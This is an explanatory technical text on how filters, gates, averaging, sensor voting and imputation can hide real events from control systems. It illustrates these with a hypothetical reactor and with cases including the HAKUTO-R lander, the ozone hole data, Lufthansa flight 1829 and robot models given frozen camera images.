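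If the filter's stated uncertainty never grows and the prediction stays at 182 °C, the gate rejects every later reading for as long as the liquid stays hot. If the variance of the prediction grows by 1 °C² a step, the gate widens. After five steps the limit is 3 × √(6 + 1), or 7.9 °C, which is still slightly too narrow. After six it is 8.5 °C, and the filter accepts the reading again. *K* is now 7/8, so the estimate jumps to 189 °C in one step.

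Even a widening gate can fail if the liquid continues to heat. If the temperature rises by 0.5 °C a step after the first rejection, the residual grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the gate grows only with the square root of that number, so the reading stays outside it. The filter needs to include uncertainty in the heating rate as well as the temperature. With a standard uncertainty of 0.5 °C a step in the rate, in addition to the growth of 1 °C² a step in the temperature variance, it would readmit the reading after five steps.

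Late readings can also fail the test. *Kalman Filtering with Uncertain and Asynchronous Measurement Epochs* warns that, in fast-changing conditions, a delay can make a filter reject an otherwise accurate measurement. In the reactor, a reading that was correct when taken but arrives ten seconds late during heating is 5 °C too low, which exceeds the 4.2 °C limit. Widening the gate would be the wrong remedy, because the filter could compare the reading with its estimate for the time of measurement if the timestamp is right.

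### HAKUTO-R Mission 1

A filter that rejected a working sensor's readings led to the loss of HAKUTO-R Mission 1, a Moon lander operated by the Japanese company ispace. The company's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023) reports that the lander began its descent from an altitude of about 100 km at 00:40 Japan time on 26 April 2023. A laser rangefinder measured its height above the ground, and software also calculated the altitude from the lander's motion, using an inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration. SpaceNews's report on the company's briefing adds that the two altitudes had converged earlier in the descent.

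The lander then passed over the rim of Atlas crater, a cliff about 3 km high, and the measured altitude correctly rose by about that much as the ground dropped. The gap between the measured and estimated altitudes was larger than the designers had expected. The software classified the sensor as faulty and rejected its altitude readings from then on.

The rest of the descent went almost exactly as planned, but about 5 km too high. The lander slowed to less than 1 metre a second, upright, and its estimated altitude reached zero. It kept sinking slowly past the scheduled landing time of about 1:43. At that speed the remaining distance would have taken more than 80 minutes, and the fuel ran out first. The lander then fell and, according to SpaceNews, hit the surface at more than 100 metres a second. The cliff explains about 3 km of the 5 km error. The rest may have built up because inertial estimates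 drift when no other measurement corrects them, though this isn't clear from ispace's account.

The designers added the gate to keep the lander stable if the rangefinder failed, since a lander that relied on a falsely high altitude could hit the ground before it had finished braking. On the company's next attempt, in June 2025, the rangefinder hardware did fail. ispace (2025) concluded that the instrument had probably deteriorated in flight or performed worse than expected. Valid measurements came too late for the lander to slow down enough. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace’s Mission 2* (2025), the software fixes made after the first crash had worked. The designers were therefore right to worry about the sensor, but a gate that rejects false altitudes can't supply the true one.

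ispace had run numerous landing simulations before its first mission, but it changed the landing site after completing its critical design review in February 2021. The original target was Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters. Mehta (2023), in *Moon Monday #129*, reports that ispace had tested the original site extensively and chose the final one only a month before the launch in December 2022. ispace concluded that its simulations had not adequately represented the terrain along the new route. Draper, an American engineering company, had developed the software, but SpaceNews reports that ispace accepted the blame and linked the failure to its own requirements.

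The width of a gate reflects an assumption about the environment. Over a plain, a sudden 3 km rise in the rangefinder's reading almost certainly means the instrument is broken, but at the edge of a deep crater a working rangefinder should show that rise. The change of site made the gate unsafe even though the code stayed the same. The same could happen in the reactor if the plant switched to a more reactive raw material and kept its old limits.

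### The Antarctic ozone readings

British scientists led by Joe Farman reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in May 1985 from ground measurements, although a NASA satellite had been measuring ozone since 1978. The popular explanation is that NASA's software had discarded the low readings as errors. Lawrence Hall of Science's *OZ6. The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, a teaching text, describes a computer instructed to ignore anything outside the expected range.

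Bhartia and McPeters, two NASA scientists who worked on the data, give a different account in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018). They explain that the software calculated ozone from ultraviolet light using 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere, which covered totals from 200 to 650 Dobson units, the usual measure of ozone. The calculation wasn't reliable far outside that range, so the software flagged such results. In a letter in IMS Bulletin's *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990), McPeters put the threshold at 180 units and insisted that the software never threw data out. He traced the myth to a colleague's wrong answer in a television interview.

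Processing ran about nine months behind, so the team reached the data for October 1983 only in the middle of 1984. The number of flags rose suddenly, and the team noticed within hours. To check whether the satellite was at fault, they compared its readings with those from the ground station at the South Pole, which had reported about 300 units where the satellite showed less than 180. The station's readings were wrong because its staff had measured at the wrong wavelengths, but nobody knew this yet. Correct readings from the station in October 1984 confirmed the satellite's. The team submitted a summary of its findings to a conference that December, five months before the British paper appeared, and presented a map of the hole in August 1985.

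Farman gave a different account in a British Library interview, which a reader quotes in the comments on Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017). He said that the software had flagged about 70 per cent of the October data and that nobody was looking. The conference summary of December 1984 counts against his claim that nobody was looking, and Farman himself thought NASA knew by about January 1985.

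In *Discovering the ozone hole*, Kleespies (2015) recalls that in the winter of 1978 he plotted where NASA's software had failed to produce an acceptable result from satellite data of 1970–71. One reason for failure was an ozone value below about 200 units, and most failures were over the Antarctic. Senior colleagues discussed the plot for most of an hour without resolving the matter. Kleespies now considers it an early sign of ozone loss, though the plot alone couldn't have distinguished ozone loss from a weakness in the calculation.

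The software flagged real events as suspect but did not delete the data, and a false ground measurement and slow processing delayed the discovery more than the flagging did. The popular story is wrong about the deletion and mostly wrong about the delay. Because NASA had kept the flagged data, it could extend the profiles to lower values and reprocess the readings. The lander's software had to decide during the descent, with nobody to investigate the rejected readings.

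### Choosing a filter and noticing what it hides

Before looking at the noise, a designer can work out how much smoothing the reactor can tolerate. If 2 °C of the safety margin is available for lag and the temperature changes at 0.5 °C a second, the time constants of all the filters in the chain can total at most 4 seconds. The transmitter's default damping of 5 seconds already exceeds this, so someone would have to reduce it before adding another filter. If the signal is then too noisy, it is better to find the source of the noise than to smooth the signal further.

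A short median filter suits isolated spikes, and a low-pass filter suits continuous jitter. Where both occur, the median filter should come first so that it removes the spikes before they reach the low-pass filter. A deadband should be small compared with the sensor's uncertainty. Switching off historian compression is safest for data that will train a model, because compression permanently discards readings.

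A control system can also filter the same signal in two ways. The feed valve can follow a smoothed temperature while the trip that quenches the reactor uses a lightly filtered one. A learned controller can receive both, because a growing difference between them is an early sign of rapid heating.

A gate makes sense only if the system can manage for a while without the sensor whose readings it rejects. The gate also needs a way to start accepting that sensor's readings again. In a bulletin on navigation filters, NASA (2020) recommends that operators be able to override the gate and reset the filter's uncertainty without changing its estimate. It also recommends keeping a backup estimate that no measurement has altered since the start, so that the filter can restart from it. These measures help when people are monitoring the spacecraft, but a lander in its last minutes, or a reactor that can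 run away in 16 seconds, needs automatic versions of them.

The record of rejected readings is the best place to look for a real event that the filter has hidden. With one reading a second and normally distributed, unrelated errors, chance should produce two rejections in a row about once in a day and a half, and three in a row about once in 20 months. Real errors don't fully meet these assumptions, but a longer run almost always means that the sensor has failed or the model is wrong. Checking whether the rejected readings agree with one another also helps. A broken rangefinder may return scattered or frozen values, but if the readings jump once and then fall at the rate implied by the lander's motion, the rangefinder is probably working. Rejections that cluster in one place or one operating mode, as they did over Antarctica, also point to something real or to a gap in the model.

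A filter's residuals should scatter around zero, but they may drift to one side before the filter starts rejecting readings. Ten in a row with the same sign would occur by chance only about once in 500 sets of ten. An estimate may also conflict with other data in the system. The lander's estimated altitude was zero, yet it had not touched the ground. In the reactor, a steady temperature estimate would be suspicious if the cooling valve kept opening further.

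None of these checks works if the filter discards readings without reporting them. Farman's remedy was a short message stating how much data the software had disregarded that month. A controller needs to receive the unfiltered reading, the prediction and the number of consecutive rejections at every step. In the reactor, a third rejected high reading in a row could trigger a comparison with the other two thermometers and a reduced feed. Reducing the feed for a false reading would lose 0.05 of a batch, while a runaway after ignoring a true one would lose the equivalent of 100 batches.

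## Averaging readings and combining sensors

Before the controller receives any readings, software may combine those taken by one thermometer over a minute, by sensors in different places, or by several sensors in the same place. The combined number is usually a better estimate of the average temperature than any single reading, but the average temperature doesn't always determine whether the reactor is safe.

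### Averages over time and space

Suppose the liquid is at 180 °C for 50 seconds and at 192 °C for the next 10. The average over the minute is (50 × 180 + 10 × 192) / 60 = 182 °C. This average is 8 °C below the 190 °C limit, although the liquid has been above the limit for the last 10 seconds.

An excursion of height *h* that lasts *d* seconds raises an average over *W* seconds by *h* × *d* / *W*. A 12 °C excursion would have to last 50 seconds to bring the one-minute average to 190 °C. If the software averages each clock minute separately, an excursion can span two minutes. The same 10 seconds at 192 °C, split evenly between them, would produce two averages of 181 °C.

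The average temperature is misleading because harm isn't proportional to temperature, so the average harm can't be calculated from it. A steady 182 °C does the reactor no harm, but 10 seconds at 192 °C can start a runaway reaction. When harm rises smoothly with temperature, the average still misleads, but by less. As a rule of thumb, many reactions double in speed with every 10 °C rise. Such a reaction would run 15 per cent faster at a steady 182 °C than at 180 °C, but over the minute in the example it runs 22 per cent faster on average. A controller that calculates the extra heat from the average temperature therefore misses about a third of it.

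Mathematicians call the general rule Jensen's inequality. If harm rises more and more steeply as the reading increases, the harm at the average reading is never greater than the average harm, and it is usually smaller. If harm levels off, the harm at the average reading is usually larger instead. An average keeps all the information that matters only when the outcome is proportional to the reading, as the total feed over an hour is to the feed rate. An average can fail badly when both extremes are harmful. A patient whose blood glucose is 2.5 millimoles per litre for half the night and 9.5 for the other half has a healthy average of 6.0, but 2.5 is dangerously low.

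The software can send the highest reading in each minute along with the average. The highest of 60 noisy readings tends to exceed the true value by more than two standard deviations of the noise, so an alarm limit applied to it will cause false alarms unless the noise is small. The highest five-second average is less sensitive to noise and would still have shown 192 °C.

Averages over space hide hot spots in the same way. If nine-tenths of the vessel is at 182 °C and one-tenth is at 200 °C, the average is 183.8 °C, but the reaction may already be running away in the hot part. If one of the three thermometers is in that part, the readings are 182, 182 and 200 °C, with a mean of 188 °C and a median of 182 °C. A method that discards the odd reading to protect the controller from a broken sensor would then discard the only reading that shows the danger.

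A designer has to decide whether the sensors measure the same thing before choosing how to combine their readings. In a well-stirred vessel they do, so an odd reading is probably a fault. In a vessel packed with solid catalyst, temperatures differ from place to place, so acting on the highest reading is safer, although it causes more false alarms. No way of combining the readings will reveal a hot spot that lies between the thermometers.

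### Mean, median, voting and intervals

If the reactor is well stirred and one thermometer has stuck at 150 °C while the other two correctly read 189 °C, the mean is 176 °C. While the fault lasts, the mean won't reach 190 °C until the liquid is at 210 °C. Averaging doesn't protect against even one faulty sensor, because a single bad reading can move the mean by any amount.

Taking the median, which aviation engineers call mid-value selection, gives 189 °C. The median lies within the range of the correct readings as long as the faulty sensors are a minority, so three sensors can tolerate one fault of any size and five can tolerate two. The median is slightly less precise than the mean. The thermometers' independent errors of 0.8 °C shrink to about 0.46 °C in the mean of three and about 0.54 °C in the median.

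If a second thermometer sticks at 150 °C, the median is 150 °C, even though the remaining thermometer still reads 189 °C. The mean, 163 °C, is now closer to the true temperature but would be just as useless for preventing a runaway.

Two-out-of-three voting combines decisions instead of temperatures. Each thermometer has its own trip, set for example at 188 °C, and the system quenches the reactor when at least two trips operate. For a single limit, this gives the same result as comparing the median temperature with that limit, but three separate circuits can do the comparing, so the decision does not depend on a single calculation. Voting also balances two kinds of mistake. If any one thermometer could trigger the quench, a single false high reading would ruin a batch, and if all three had to agree, one stuck thermometer could prevent the quench. A plant can also use a different vote for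 each action, so that one high reading reduces the feed, which costs little, and two high readings quench the reactor.

Interval fusion combines ranges. Keith Marzullo devised the best-known version for his doctoral dissertation in 1984 to obtain an accurate time from several unreliable clocks, and a refined version is part of the Network Time Protocol, which keeps computers' clocks in step. It works as follows:

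1. Each sensor supplies a range that should contain the true value. With a margin of 2 °C, readings of 189, 188 and 150 °C become 187–191, 186–190 and 148–152.
2. The software sorts the ends of the ranges from lowest to highest.
3. It moves up the list and keeps a count, adding one where a range begins and subtracting one where a range ends.
4. The result is the stretch where the count is highest. Here the count reaches two between 187 and 190 °C, so the result is 187–190 °C.

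Unlike the median, this method can show that no two sensors agree. If the readings are 189, 170 and 150 °C, the median is 170 °C, even though the other two readings differ from it by 19 and 20 °C. No two of the three ranges overlap, so the software can report that it has no reliable value.

| Readings (°C) | Mean | Median | Two-out-of-three trip at 188 °C | Intervals of ±2 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
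| 189, 189, 150 | 176 | 189 | Quenches | 187–191 |
| 189, 150, 150 | 163 | 150 | Does not quench | 148–152 |
| 189, 170, 150 | 170 | 170 | Does not quench | No overlap |

A narrow overlap between two sensors' ranges can mean that the sensors almost disagree, but it is easily mistaken for a precise result. For example, thermometer readings of 189.0 and 185.1 °C give ranges that overlap by only 0.1 °C. If the margins around the readings are too narrow, the ranges of healthy sensors will often fail to overlap, and if they are too wide, a drifting sensor will go unnoticed.

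All the fault-tolerant methods assume that faults are independent. Suppose each thermometer has a 1 in 100 chance of being stuck low when the reactor overheats. If the faults are independent, the chance that at least two of the three are stuck is about 3 in 10,000. Now suppose that one fault in twenty has a cause that affects all three thermometers, such as a wrong setting that a technician copied to each. This adds 5 in 10,000, which is more than the independent faults contribute. With five thermometers, the chance that independent faults leave a majority stuck would fall to about 1 in 100,000, but the chance that a shared cause affects them all would stay at 5 in 10,000.

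### Lufthansa flight 1829

On 5 November 2014, an Airbus A321 carrying 109 people was climbing after take-off from Bilbao to Munich. Two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze at almost the same angle, and the flight computers pushed the nose down. Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU) describes the incident in its *Interim Report* (2015), which includes Airbus's analysis of the recorded data.

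About eight minutes after take-off, at around 19,500 feet and an outside temperature of −35 °C, sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving. The flight recorder stored constant angles of 4.2° and 4.6° for them, while Airbus's analysis gives 4.5°. These readings did no harm at first, but the angle at which the computers' stall protection begins to act falls as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound. By Mach 0.675 this threshold had fallen to 4.2°, which was 0.3° below the angle calculated from the stuck sensors.

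The autopilot was still flying the aircraft and would have disengaged by itself only at 1° above the threshold. The crew noticed something odd on the speed display, and the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot at 8:03:52. The protection became active at once and lowered the nose. Over 15 seconds the co-pilot pulled his sidestick up to three-quarters of the way back, but the nose dropped from 4.5° above the horizon to 3.5° below it, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. After about 45 seconds the commander took over and pulled fully back. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before levelling off at about 27,000 feet, and the commander had to keep the stick more than halfway back to hold it there.

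According to *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014*, sensor 3 was not frozen, but it had no influence on the nose-down command because the computers used only sensors 1 and 2 in their calculations as long as they had rejected neither. The two frozen sensors therefore caused the dive without outvoting sensor 3, which the computers rejected at 8:04:54, about a minute after the dive began.

The computers rejected the correct sensor because, according to Airbus's description of the check, they compared each angle with the mean of all three. Suppose the true angle was 1.5° and the frozen sensors both read 4.5°. The mean would be 3.5°, so the correct sensor would be 2° away from it and each frozen sensor only 1° away. When two sensors agree on a wrong value, the correct one is always twice as far from the mean as they are, so it exceeds the limit first.

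The rejection also misled the people looking for the fault. The aircraft's fault display showed a failure message for sensor 3, and maintenance staff on the ground suggested turning off its data unit if necessary. The crew did so at 8:36, saw no change and turned it back on. At 8:52, after looking at the angles from all three sensors, the maintenance staff wrote that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. The crew turned off data unit 2 at 8:59. The computers had already rejected unit 3, so only unit 1 was left, and they switched to a mode without the stall protection. The commander no longer had to pull on the stick. The aircraft landed safely in Munich at 9:49, and nobody was hurt.

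When the manufacturer examined the three sensors afterwards, BFU's investigators saw no contamination, damage or defect that would explain the blockage. All three would therefore probably have passed a test on the ground. A check on each sensor's own movement would have been more likely to detect the blockage. By the time the crew disengaged the autopilot, both angles had been constant for more than six minutes while the aircraft climbed and then turned. A vane that moves freely in the airflow is unlikely to give a constant reading for that long, and software can detect this without comparing the sensor with the others.

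In December 2014 Airbus told crews to turn off two of the three data units if this happened, and the European aviation regulator, EASA, made the procedure mandatory the next day. EASA (2012) had already published an emergency procedure for blocked sensors with the same step, apparently for A320-family aircraft with certain modifications. The Lufthansa crew had found nothing in their handbook for the situation. EASA later superseded its emergency measure with a directive on replacing angle-of-attack sensors across the A320 family (EASA, 2015).

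An earlier fault of the same kind had the opposite effect. Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the French investigation describes an A320 check flight near Perpignan in November 2008. Three days before, staff had rinsed the aircraft with high-pressure water, probably without masking the sensors properly, and water froze inside at least two of them. Sensors 1 and 2 stuck at 4.2° and 3.7°. At about 4,000 feet the crew slowed down to test the stall protection, which never acted because the computers were still using the low angles from cruising flight. Sensor 3 was working and set off a stall warning, but the crew lost control and all seven people on board died. An angle of about 4° was too low for this flight but too high for the other, so a designer can't assume that a stuck sensor will fail in the safe direction.

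The MCAS software on the original Boeing 737 MAX, which pushed the nose down when the angle of attack seemed too high, used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. False high angles from that sensor activated MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. On both flights the other sensor gave a very different angle, so a comparison would have revealed the fault. Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors and keeps MCAS off if they disagree too much, because comparing two sensors can't show which one is wrong. The comparison wouldn't have helped on the Lufthansa flight, where the two frozen sensors gave angles within half a degree of each other.

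### Sensors of one type or of several

Identical sensors are easier to buy, calibrate and repair. They also respond at the same speed, so software can compare their readings closely. Two of the reactor's thermometers typically differ by 1.1 °C. An alarm that goes off when they differ by three times that, about 3.4 °C, would rarely be false and would catch a thermometer that had drifted by 5 °C.

But identical sensors tend to fail together under the same conditions. Aviation Week's *Bird Strike Damage Led To Air France A350 Airspeed Incident, BEA Says* reports that the radome, the cover on the aircraft's nose, collapsed in 2023, probably because of insufficient maintenance after a bird strike. This one damaged part made the airspeed readings unreliable.

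Sensors that work on different principles are less likely to share a fault. Suppose the plant adds a thermocouple, which has a standard uncertainty of 2 °C and senses temperature through a small voltage between two metals. The difference between its reading and a platinum thermometer's has a typical size of √(1² + 2²), or 2.2 °C, so the alarm must be set at about 6.7 °C. This alarm would miss the 5 °C drift but would catch an 8 °C calibration error that all three platinum thermometers shared.

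The thermocouple has other drawbacks. If it responds 10 seconds faster than the platinum thermometers, the readings will differ by 5 °C during rapid heating even when every sensor is healthy. The alarm then needs an even wider margin or a correction for the lag. Technicians also need other spare parts and another calibration procedure. The gain in accuracy is small, because even the best weighted average of one platinum thermometer and the thermocouple reduces the uncertainty only from 1.0 to 0.9 °C.

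The thermocouple therefore works better as a check than as part of the average. The controller could use the median of the three platinum thermometers and reduce the feed whenever the thermocouple disagreed with that median for several seconds. The thermocouple should have its own input card, power supply and, if possible, software. If the budget covers only three sensors, three of the same kind are better when individual drift is the more likely fault, and a mixture is better when ice, dirt or a shared calibration mistake is more likely.

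### Learned fusion with one corrupted input

Cars and robots usually combine sensors of different types, such as cameras and LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. Often a neural network combines the inputs, having learned from examples how to use each one. A designer can work out how many faults a median tolerates by counting the readings, but has to measure a network's tolerance, which can differ for each kind of fault.

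*Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly et al., 2026) tested car detectors whose camera and LiDAR were connected, synchronised and calibrated but delivered degraded data. One detector scored 85.9 out of 100 on clean data. Random noise in either the camera image or the LiDAR data lowered the score only to about 81, but simulated snow lowered it to 34.6 and fog to 45.1. Bad weather can degrade both sensors at once, which may explain much of the difference. The researchers then trained small modules to correct the data just before the detector combined it. These raised the score to 54.7 in snow and 60.3 in fog, still far below the score on clean data.

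Combining a good sensor with a corrupted one can give a worse result than using the good sensor alone. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) identifies this as a recurring failure in systems that label the objects in a three-dimensional scene, and reports that leading systems lost 5 to 16 points under sensor failures and calibration drift. *Diverse via bounded Agreement* (2026) found the same for RFID, a radio-tag signal, in a model that combined several kinds of sensor. Removing the bad input doesn't always fix the problem. *SiMO* (2026) explains that the later parts of many networks have learned to work only with combined data, so they fail when one sensor's data arrives uncombined.

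For robots, a frozen camera image is equivalent to a held value, and a black image to a missing one. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in simulation using π0.5 and GR00T, models that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Each model had one camera on the scene and one on the robot's wrist. When the scene camera's image was black, π0.5 completed 29 per cent of its tasks and GR00T 52 per cent. When the image was frozen, each completed less than 10 per cent.

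The physical effects differed even more. When the wrist camera was black from the start, π0.5 knocked other objects out of place in 5 per cent of trials and never pressed on anything with sustained high force. When the image was frozen, it knocked objects out of place in 43 per cent of trials and pressed with sustained high force in 36 per cent. With the frozen image, the arm at first moved almost as it would have with a live one, and went wrong only as the image became outdated. But if the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed, a black image led to more dropped objects than a frozen one. In a small test on a real arm, with ten trials for each fault, π0.5 succeeded nine times with the scene camera black and five times with it frozen, but never with either fault in the wrist camera.

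It is hard to predict which input a model depends on. In *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), robot models still succeeded 93 per cent of the time when their arm position data was noisy, apparently because they relied on the cameras. *PredVLA* (2026) describes a small model that depended more on its joint data. Replacing half of its images with images from unrelated trials changed its success rate by less than 5 points, but replacing a quarter of its joint data lowered the rate by nearly 50 points on one set of tasks. The two tests used different kinds of corruption, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from the models.

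Several designs are meant to make the network rely less on a bad input. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) skips the combining step when one sensor is absent or corrupted, and *SARFusion* (2026) chooses between camera, LiDAR and combined data for each object. Both depend on recognising the bad input, which is the difficult part. *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (2026) tested learned reliability weights on medical data with kinds of corruption that were absent from training. The model gave much less weight to corrupted laboratory results, but its weighting failed when the heart recordings were severely corrupted.

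Training with faults helps, but unevenly. When Suh and colleagues blacked out a camera in a fifth of π0.5's training examples, the model's success rate with a frozen scene camera rose from 3 to 53 per cent. In some conditions, however, the same kind of training made the robot touch more objects it should have avoided. The evidence comes mostly from simulation and recorded data. *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely tested real robots that lose vision at random moments during a task.

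Some faults are easier to detect before the data reaches the network than inside it. A run of identical camera frames almost certainly means the image has frozen. Software can then remove the old image and slow or stop the arm, provided stopping is safe. Suh and colleagues tested part of this approach by replacing the frozen camera's data with an average taken from normal training images. With π0.5, this reduced unwanted contact, displaced objects and excessive joint speeds. When they replaced a black image from the scene camera in the same way, success rose from 23 to 65 per cent, but the share of trials in which the robot displaced other objects doubled to 13 per cent. They suggest that the model may have treated the average as a real view and so moved more freely.

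## Filling in missing readings

Imputing a missing reading (estimating it from other data) can be much more accurate than holding the last reading. In the reactor, for example, two working thermometers give a good idea of what the third would have read. But an imputation method usually learns from the readings that arrived, so its estimates are reliable only if the missing readings followed the same pattern, which depends on why they are missing.

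### Why readings go missing

In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin divided missing data into three cases, and his classification is still standard.

- Missing completely at random: the chance of losing a reading has nothing to do with the temperature or with anything else in the data. An example is a radio link that drops one message in ten because of outside interference.
- Missing at random: the chance depends on other quantities that the system recorded but, once these are known, not on the missing value itself. Suppose the feed pump's motor disturbs the radio link. The liquid is hotter when the pump runs, so the lost readings are hotter than average. But the record shows when the pump was running, and during those periods the losses are unrelated to the temperature.
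- Missing not at random: the chance depends on the missing value, even after accounting for everything on record. An example is a transmitter that overheats and cuts out when the liquid is above 185 °C.

*Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, a section of Stef van Buuren's textbook, notes that MCAR (missing completely at random) is often unrealistic and that modern methods generally assume MAR (missing at random). For a system that takes physical action, MNAR (missing not at random) matters most, because the event a sensor is meant to detect may also disable it. For example, heat can destroy a transmitter, and a flood can short-circuit a level gauge.

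Suppose the overheating transmitter should have sent 100 readings. The 90 that arrived average 178 °C, and the 10 lost ones would have averaged 192 °C. The true average is

(90 × 178 + 10 × 192) / 100 = 179.4 °C.

If the software fills the gaps with the average of the readings that arrived, the filled record has an average of 178 °C, an error of only 1.4 °C. But it contains no temperature above 185 °C, so a model that learns from it has no examples of the reactor overheating. The filled record also varies less than the complete record would have. If the readings in each group have a standard deviation of 3 °C, filling the gaps this way reduces the standard deviation of the whole record from 5.2 °C to 2.8 °C.

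Imputation also hides the fact that a reading is missing, which can be a warning. Suppose the liquid is above 185 °C a tenth of the time and the link loses 1 reading in 100 for unrelated reasons. Out of 1,000 readings, heat removes 100 and the link loses 9 of the other 900. When a reading is missing, there is therefore a 92 per cent chance that the liquid is above 185 °C. Software that fills the gap with 178 °C replaces a strong warning with a normal temperature.

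The readings that arrived can't show whether a gap belongs to the second case or the third, because the evidence would be in the missing values. The University of Groningen's *Missing data* (2018), a set of teaching slides, therefore recommends a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation under different assumptions. In the example, filling the gaps with 178, 185 or 192 °C gives an average of 178, 178.7 or 179.4 °C, respectively. Imputation can't settle a decision that would change within that range of averages.

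An engineer can also investigate the cause directly by heating the transmitter on a bench to see whether it cuts out. Comparing the gaps with another thermometer's readings helps too. If that thermometer keeps working above 185 °C, the third case nearly becomes the second, because the record contains a good measurement of the temperature that caused the loss.

### Ways of filling a gap

Interpolation fills a gap using the readings on either side. Data historians use it to reconstruct their compressed records. A live control system doesn't have the later reading yet, so it can only extrapolate from earlier ones.

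Using the reading after a gap can make estimates of the missing values much more accurate. Suppose a thermometer has negligible error and the temperature wanders at random, with the variance of its change growing by 1 °C² per second. Five seconds after the last reading, a live estimate has a standard uncertainty of √5, or 2.2 °C. If another reading arrives five seconds later, interpolating between the two reduces the uncertainty at the midpoint to √2.5, or 1.6 °C. As with records reconstructed by a data historian, the filled values also vary less than the real ones and contain information from the later reading, which a live model won't have.

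Regression estimates the missing reading from other quantities measured at the same moment. An engineer uses data from periods when every sensor worked to fit a formula that predicts the reactor's temperature from, say, the feed rate and the cooling water temperature, then puts the current values into it. If the temperature has a standard deviation of 3 °C and a correlation of 0.9 with the formula's result, the estimates have a standard deviation of only 2.7 °C, and the true temperatures scatter around them with a standard deviation of 1.3 °C. The software should send 1.3 °C with each estimate as its standard uncertainty, and a larger figure in unfamiliar conditions.

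A regression estimate also adds no independent evidence. If the software fills a gap in thermometer 1 from thermometer 2, the two agree perfectly, and a two-out-of-three vote counts thermometer 2 twice. For the overheating transmitter, the engineer can fit the formula only to temperatures below 185 °C and must also assume that it holds at higher temperatures.

A soft sensor applies the same idea permanently. A laboratory may measure the concentration of unreacted raw material once an hour, while a soft sensor estimates it every minute from the temperature, feed and cooling. To build one, an engineer matches each laboratory result with the sensor readings from the time of sampling and fits a model to the pairs. Each new laboratory result can then correct the model.

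Other soft sensors rely on physics. If cooling water flows past the reactor at 10 kilograms a second and warms by 5 °C, it removes about 10 × 4.2 × 5 = 210 kilowatts of heat. If the two water thermometers have independent errors of 0.5 °C each, the temperature difference is uncertain by 0.7 °C and the heat by 14 per cent, or about 30 kilowatts. A calibration error that both thermometers share cancels out when software subtracts one reading from the other, but remains when software averages them.

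A soft sensor's error usually grows when the plant operates outside the conditions in its training data, for example after a change of catalyst, but its output may look as steady as before. Laboratory results may also be missing not at random, since staff have little time to take samples during an upset. An accuracy figure based on ordinary samples is then weak evidence of how the soft sensor performs in an upset.

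Learned sequence models predict the next reading from the recent history of all the sensors. A common choice is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that carries forward a summary of earlier inputs. During a long gap, the model uses each prediction as an input for the next, so errors can build up while the output stays smooth and plausible. The model produces a single number with no measure of uncertainty unless the designer also trains it to estimate its own error.

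Multiple imputation keeps several plausible values instead of one. The standard procedure, also due to Rubin, has four steps:

1. Fit a model that gives the probability of each possible value, based on the data that arrived.
2. Draw several values at random for each gap, which produces several complete records.
3. Carry out the same calculation on every record.
4. Average the results, and include the differences between them in the stated uncertainty.

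With *K* filled records, the variance of the combined result is *W* + (1 + 1/*K*) × *B*. *W* is the average of the variances the records' results would have if all their values were real, and *B* is the variance between the results. Suppose five filled records give average temperatures of 179.0, 179.2, 179.4, 179.6 and 179.8 °C, each with a standard uncertainty of 0.3 °C. *W* is 0.09 and *B* is 0.10, so the combined variance is 0.21 and the standard uncertainty is 0.46 °C. Filling the gaps only once would have given a standard uncertainty of 0.3 °C.

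For a live decision, the individual draws are more useful than their average. If five draws for the current temperature are 182, 185, 187, 189 and 192 °C, the average of 187 °C is below the reactor's limit, but one of the draws is above it.

The draws reflect the true uncertainty only if the model behind them is right. For the overheating transmitter, a model fitted to the surviving readings might put all five draws below 185 °C, giving a small uncertainty around a wrong value. In a simulation in *Missing data mechanism*, an online statistics text, multiple imputation came close to the true answer in Rubin's first two cases but not in the third, while dropping the incomplete records worked only in the first.

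Industry has no settled way to pass this uncertainty on to the system that acts on the value. Eskue and Macali (2026), in *Ensuring Data Accuracy, Completeness, and Interpretation in Advanced Manufacturing*, list usable imputation under uncertainty among the gaps in their field and propose their own method.

### Experiments with controllers that fill gaps

A controller that learns while it acts has a harder task than a statistician with a finished data set, because it must fill each gap immediately and its guess affects both its next action and the data it collects afterwards. Chasalow, Wu and Murphy (2025), in *Missing Data Multiple Imputation for Tabular Q-Learning in Online RL*, tested multiple imputation in this setting. Their program used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of the reward to expect from each action in each state. It had to cross an 8-by-8 grid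 to a goal without stepping into a pond, while random wind and flooding made the crossing harder. At each step it was meant to receive its column, its row and a colour that signalled danger, but any of the three could be missing.

The program kept up to ten versions of its recent path. It filled the gaps in each version with values drawn from the movements it had learned so far, then chose at random among the resulting recommended actions. The researchers ran each method for 50,000 steps, averaged the results over five trials, and reported each method at its best settings.

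In the first test, each of the three values went missing independently with the same probability. All the imputation methods did about equally well when few values were missing. As more went missing, ten imputed versions did better than one, and better than simple substitutes such as the last observed position. Most of the gain came from the first five versions. A single imputed path was competitive until the missing rate reached 40 per cent, when 78 per cent of the states lacked at least one value. Beyond that it did very badly, probably because a wrong guess about one position led to a worse guess about the next.

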